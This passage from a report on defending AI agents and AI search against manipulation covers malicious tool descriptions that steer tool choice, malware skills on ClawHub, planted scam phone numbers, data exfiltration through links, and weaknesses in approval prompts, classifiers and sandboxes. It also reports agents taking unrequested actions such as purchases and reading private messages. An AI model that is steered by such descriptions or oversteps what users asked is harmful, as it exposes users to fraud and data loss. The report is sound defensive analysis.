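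Rewriting the descriptions makes more sense as a defence. Sneh and colleagues had the model restate every tool's description in neutral language before choosing. Averaged over the six models, the share of calls that went to the tool with the fixed sentences fell from 65.0% to 27.5%, not far above an equal share. With the tailored text, the share fell only from 55.7% to 39.4%, and it rose back to 48.5% when the attacker prepared for the defence. The tailored attack may have held up better because it also changed tool names, which the defence didn't rewrite. A neutral summary also can't correct a false claim about what a tool does.

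Dai and colleagues tested five detectors built or adapted to find malicious tools. One, based on a language model, flagged 85% of ToolHijacker's descriptions but none from the researchers' own attack or the Attractive Metadata Attack. The other four flagged at most 9% of the descriptions from any of the three attacks.

People did no better at spotting malicious descriptions. Dai and colleagues asked volunteers to rank one honest description and five malicious ones from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The honest description had an average rank of 4.03, and the researchers' own malicious description averaged 4.00. Many applications show the description and ask the user to confirm before running a tool, but a user who sees nothing wrong with the description has no reason to refuse.

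### Laboratory libraries and real agents

All these studies put the hostile tool where the agent could find it. Real users often connect only a few servers that they or their employer chose, so a stranger's tool never reaches their agents. The results apply better to agents that can search an open registry themselves, such as OpenClaw.

Both Shi and colleagues and Yeon and colleagues used search programs that match tools by similarity of meaning. *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (2026) reports that leading agent products instead keep a hand-picked set of tools always available and search the rest by keywords or text patterns. An attack designed for one kind of search may do worse on the other, although a publisher can easily put the right keywords in a description.

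None of these studies documents a criminal using a tool's description to get an agent to choose it. Silverfort's demonstration on ClawHub comes close, but the agent there cited a score raised by fake downloads. Most of the real malware on ClawHub needed a person or an agent to follow an instruction after installing the skill. Criminals may not yet need a subtler method. A successful attack through a tool's description would also be hard to notice, because the agent would complete the task and the description would look normal.

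Ordinary companies have a more immediate reason to use these methods. A seller paid per call earns money each time a model selects its tool, and can add praise to the tool's description for free. Faghih and colleagues doubt that making models less sensitive to wording will solve the problem, and want agents to have reliable records of how tools have behaved. Download counts are a crude record of this kind, and the counts on ClawHub were easy to fake.

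## Design measures that limit the exposure

Companies can act at any of the three steps. They can keep planted content away from assistants and users (reach), make it less convincing (acceptance), or block the harmful action after someone has believed it (action). The evidence is best for blocking actions, because researchers can count how often a person or program lets a dangerous one through.

### Search rules

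Google's spam policy already forbids most of the planted pages in these cases. It covers content added to hacked sites, spam on forums and file hosts, and pages with false contact details for a business. Because Google's AI answers draw on its ordinary search index, penalizing a page can protect both people who read the links and people who read only the summary.

The rules depend on Google finding the pages. When ranking results, Google generally presumes that a new page is as good as the rest of its website. A university's new page therefore doesn't have to build its own reputation first, but a scammer's document on the same site gets the same advantage.

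Google limits this advantage through its site reputation policy, which applies to outside content that a site hosts mainly because the site already ranks well, such as sponsored payday loan reviews on an educational site. In most of the world, Google's reviewers can penalise such pages. In the European Economic Area, Google may instead treat that part of the site as separate and gradually come to rank it on its own merits. Forums and comment sections are exempt everywhere. The exemption is reasonable because they exist to publish other people's writing, but it leaves planted Reddit comments to volunteer moderators and the general rule against user-generated spam.

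These rules apply to Google's own search results, and other companies' AI search engines don't have to follow them. The rules also wouldn't have stopped attackers from promoting shared chats through ads, which Google handled by suspending the advertising accounts.

### Verified names and fixed versions

The official registry for MCP servers, which supply agents with tools, checks who is publishing. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* explains that every server's name begins with a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved they control. The GitHub user "alice", for example, can publish only under names that start with io.github.alice. To use a company's domain, a publisher must add a record to the domain's settings or put a file on its website. Model Context Protocol has also changed the rules for GitHub organisations so that only owners, and no longer ordinary members,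 can publish or overwrite servers under the organisation's name.

Publishers also can't change a version's registry entry after publication, so an update needs a new version number. For one package format, MCPB, the entry must include a SHA-256 hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents that changes if the file does. According to Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types*, the program that installs the package checks the hash, but the registry doesn't.

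The table applies both measures to attacks on skill registries, where they would work in much the same way.

| Attack | Verified publisher name | Fixed, hashed version |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders publish under "@OpenClaw/" names | Stops it | No effect |
| A publisher uses a misspelling of a known name | Little effect | No effect |
| A publisher adds malware to a harmless skill | No effect | Stops a silent change, but not an update the user accepts |
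| A skill tells the user to install malware from another site | No effect | No effect |
| A financial skill fetches paid links from its publisher's website | No effect | No effect |

In the last two rows, the harmful material is outside the package, so an attacker can change it without changing the package. Neither measure would have stopped ClawHavoc, the campaign that filled ClawHub with fake prerequisites.

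The MCP registry leaves security scanning to the sites that host the code and to the marketplaces that copy its listings. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam, including servers whose descriptions are stuffed with marketing copy unrelated to what they do. They keep low-quality or insecure servers and those that do the same thing as others. When they delete a server, its entry normally stays readable with a "deleted" label, and each marketplace has to act on that label. Because marketplaces are expected to check for changes about once an hour, they could still list a malicious server after the maintainers have deleted it.

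### Popularity and the cost to small publishers

The official MCP registry adds no ratings, although marketplaces may add them. ClawHub's cap on how much downloads count in search rankings would have reduced the advantage Silverfort's test skill got from its downloads, but not in a list sorted by downloads. Silverfort recommends checking where a skill comes from and scanning its files instead of relying on its download count.

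The obvious substitutes for popularity in a ranking, such as a publisher's age or reputation, favour established companies. Suppose, for illustration, that one in 50 new online shops is fake. An assistant that refuses to recommend any shop less than a year old would hide 49 honest shops for every fake one. It would also miss a fake shop on an old domain that a criminal has bought.

Two studies suggest that stricter filtering can leave AI tools with less information or fewer sources. Luo and colleagues built a defence for AI search that cleans up retrieved content with GPT-4.1 and checks links with a separate detector. It reduced the risk but also removed about 10.7% of the available information. In the Cornell Tech study of planted Reddit comments, dropping every site where the public can post also removed some citations from reports.

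These results measure what readers lost, but neither study counted the visitors or sales that honest publishers lost. An average loss of a tenth could be spread evenly, or some small sites could disappear almost completely. Established brands already have an advantage in AI answers, and filtering by reputation would probably increase it.

### Labels, sources and official contact details

Labels on shared chats and other user-made pages take little effort to add, but even the clearest one, on the fake Claude download page, didn't stop the campaign that used it. A specific warning might work better if it appeared beside the command or download button, and only on pages that have one. People would soon learn to ignore the warning if it appeared on every shared recipe and essay.

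Sources would help most if readers could identify them without clicking, since Pew's browsing records show that few people click on them. An assistant could name the source next to a phone number, so that someone looking for an airline's number would see that it came from a document on a university's website. This wouldn't work against a fake page with a convincing domain, and a reader in a hurry might miss the source's name.

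The curated directory of phone numbers that two search specialists proposed to The Washington Post would protect users better than either, however many planted pages listed the same false number. The directory should also record when a company has no phone line, because scammers exploit those gaps. Otherwise the assistant might find no entry and fall back on the open web.

A directory costs money to maintain, and small businesses may wait longer for an entry or a correction. The directory's operator would also become a target for anyone who wants to change a number. But a bank's phone number rarely changes and has one authoritative source, so it is much easier to curate than most of the information people ask assistants for.

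### Warnings before a pasted command runs

Apple has added a warning to Terminal, where the Mac user in the December case pasted the malicious command. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports that the warning was added in macOS 26.4, released in March, and that Apple published an explanation in June.

Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* describes two kinds of alert. The first can appear when someone who doesn't regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a source such as a website, an email or a "chat agent". It blocks the command, but the user can choose "Paste Anyway". The second appears when macOS recognises known malware in a command or script, and Apple doesn't mention a "Paste Anyway" option for it.

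The first alert depends on the user's habits and where the command came from, so it may catch malware that Apple has never seen. Regular Terminal users don't get the alert, which also keeps it rare enough to be noticed. But this leaves out developers, who use Terminal all the time, and later campaigns targeted them with fake pages for Codex and Claude Code.

Attackers began to adapt within weeks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Atomic Stealer MacOS ClickFix Attack Bypasses Apple Security Warnings* covers April 8 research by the security company Jamf on a campaign spreading AMOS, the malware from the December case. The campaign had moved from Terminal to another program built into macOS, where victims wouldn't see the warning. Jamf's Thijs Xhaflaire still called the warning "a meaningful friction point". Apple doesn't say how many people stop when they see it, so its effect on infections is unknown.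 The warning also doesn't protect against pages that offer an app to download, such as the fake outage notice on chatgpt.com.

### Checks on links

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how Gemini uses Safe Browsing, Google's service for identifying unsafe websites, to find links that are known or likely to be dangerous and replace them with the words "suspicious link removed". Gemini also does not load images from outside addresses, which would have blocked the tracking image in Permiso's demonstration against ChatGPT. The link check is probably weakest against newly registered malicious domains, because they have no record of misuse.

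OpenAI's check has a narrower purpose. An attacker can trick an agent into opening an address that contains private information, such as the user's email address, and then read that information in the website's logs. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how ChatGPT tries to prevent this:

1. A crawler with no access to anyone's conversations records the addresses it finds on the public web.
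2. Before an agent opens an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.
3. If the address is there, it is unlikely to contain one user's private details, and the agent can open it.
4. If not, the agent tries another website or the user sees a warning.

OpenAI acknowledges that passing this check doesn't make a page trustworthy. A phishing site can be public and in the index, so the check wouldn't have stopped the fake Wells Fargo page. Although OpenAI doesn't claim this, the check might help with addresses that a model invents, because they shouldn't be in the index unless someone has registered them and the crawler has found them.

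Permiso reported its tracking image three months after OpenAI described the check. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because loading an image from a public address still reveals the reader's IP address.

OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted websites. A link on a trusted site can forward the visitor elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many false alarms that it can "train people to click through prompts without thinking".

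### Approval prompts

Many agents ask the user before they install software or run a command. This could stop a malicious skill regardless of why the agent chose it, but Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of those requests are presumably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who didn't know which behaviour the experiment was measuring. During a coding session, one permission prompt asked them to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

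| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline within sessions, since the stakes were just as low at the start. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption.

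People did much better in a shorter test. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

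| | User approves every action | Model screens actions first | User sets rules in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent, including setup | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The screening model referred all seven unrequested actions to the user, so a person had approved every one that went ahead in that group. It also removed eight approval prompts per person.

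Rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people put off the decisions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan can't say exactly why they approved so many. Yan also recruited some of this group after random assignment had ended.

The gap between 59.6% and 13.6% probably has several causes. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts, written in plain language, and should have refused more than a third of the actions. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones. Someone who has approved 50 harmless requests has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too.

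Technical wording makes this worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent had permission to act without asking, often because the user was tired of prompts. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. An approval prompt for Silverfort's test skill would have had the same weakness, because the skill looked like an ordinary email tool.

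Fewer, clearer prompts should help. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone. It also recommends that agents not treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety, but people evidently read a request when it gives them a real choice.

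### Automatic review

A classifier used in place of the person still misses some attacks. In tests that Apollo Research built to find weaknesses, Claude Code's classifier missed 12% of attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another evaluation, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The latest Claude models had resisted nearly all such attacks without auto mode, so this result is only weak evidence of how much protection the classifier adds.

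Those attempts also used hostile instructions. If a flattering description leads an agent to book through an overpriced service, a classifier that checks for destructive or unauthorised actions may not flag the booking, because the agent is doing what the user asked, but with a badly chosen tool.

The check also has to run every time a skill is installed. Silverfort built its scanner for OpenClaw as a plugin that intercepts each installation, because a model can ignore a skill that tells it to scan first. The plugin still uses the agent's language model to judge the new skill, so the verdict can still be wrong.

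### Narrow permissions and isolation

A sandbox, or isolated environment, limits what a program can reach, even a program that everyone has approved. Silverfort's skill needed to contact Outlook. If a sandbox had let it connect only to Microsoft's servers, it couldn't have sent usernames to Silverfort. A sandbox that blocked access to saved passwords would also have limited the damage from much of the malware on ClawHub, as long as any program a skill installed also ran inside the sandbox.

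Isolation works less well when an attack uses permissions the tool needs for its normal work. One malicious email skill sent the attacker a hidden copy of every message, which it could do because email skills need permission to send email. Letting the skill write drafts but not send them would stop this, but it would also make the agent less useful. A financial adviser needs no dangerous permissions to recommend whichever bank pays it.

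Permissions take work to set up. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, apparently because many users prefer convenience.

A system also has to know which permission a tool needs, and it may have to rely on a description written by the attacker. Yan built a program that sorts tools into categories, such as those that spend money or delete files, using only the names, descriptions and inputs that publishers listed for them. When a simulated user banned a category, the program failed to block 14% of the tools in it. None of those descriptions was deliberately misleading, so a dishonest publisher could probably get more tools through.

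Designers can withhold some permissions from an assistant almost entirely. In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### Teaching users or protecting them by default

The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on My Mac* (2026) argues for changing what users do. It considers technical defences important but describes them as a game of cat and mouse, because macOS gives attackers so many other mechanisms to abuse. It says the neglected cause is that people now paste text they can't understand into Terminal, partly because online advice has moved from ordinary apps to typed commands. Jamf's finding that attackers got around Apple's warning by switching programs supports this argument, because someone who refuses to run commands they can't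 understand would have been safe in either program.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) assumes that some deception will succeed. It argues that filters often can't recognise a sophisticated attack, because that is as hard as recognising a lie. One such attack, hidden in an ordinary-looking work email, succeeded in half of the tests in 2025. OpenAI wants to limit what a deceived agent can do, just as a company caps the refunds a customer-service worker can give because the worker will believe a few of the customers who lie.

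These positions overlap in practice. When ChatGPT is about to send information from a conversation to an outsider, OpenAI's system either blocks the transfer or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation. Microsoft filters prompts in Copilot and also tells users to inspect Copilot's memory. The two positions differ mainly on what should happen when the user isn't paying attention.

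The evidence favours automatic limits on commands and installations. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown, and in Li and Aral's experiment, a short explanation of how AI search works did not change trust on average. However, Shaw and Nave found that people improved when they were paid for correct answers and given immediate feedback. None of these experiments tested a full course of training.

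Users may not notice when a design protects them poorly. Yan's participants reported similarly high levels of control in all three groups, although those who wrote their own rules blocked far fewer unrequested actions.

Automatic limits also fail in some of these cases. After someone dials a false support number, the fraud happens in a conversation the assistant can't see, and a buyer at a fake shop intends to pay. Education is more useful there, especially when it teaches a habit instead of asking people to spot fakes. Calling the number on the back of a bank card, for example, works even if the number in the AI answer looks convincing.
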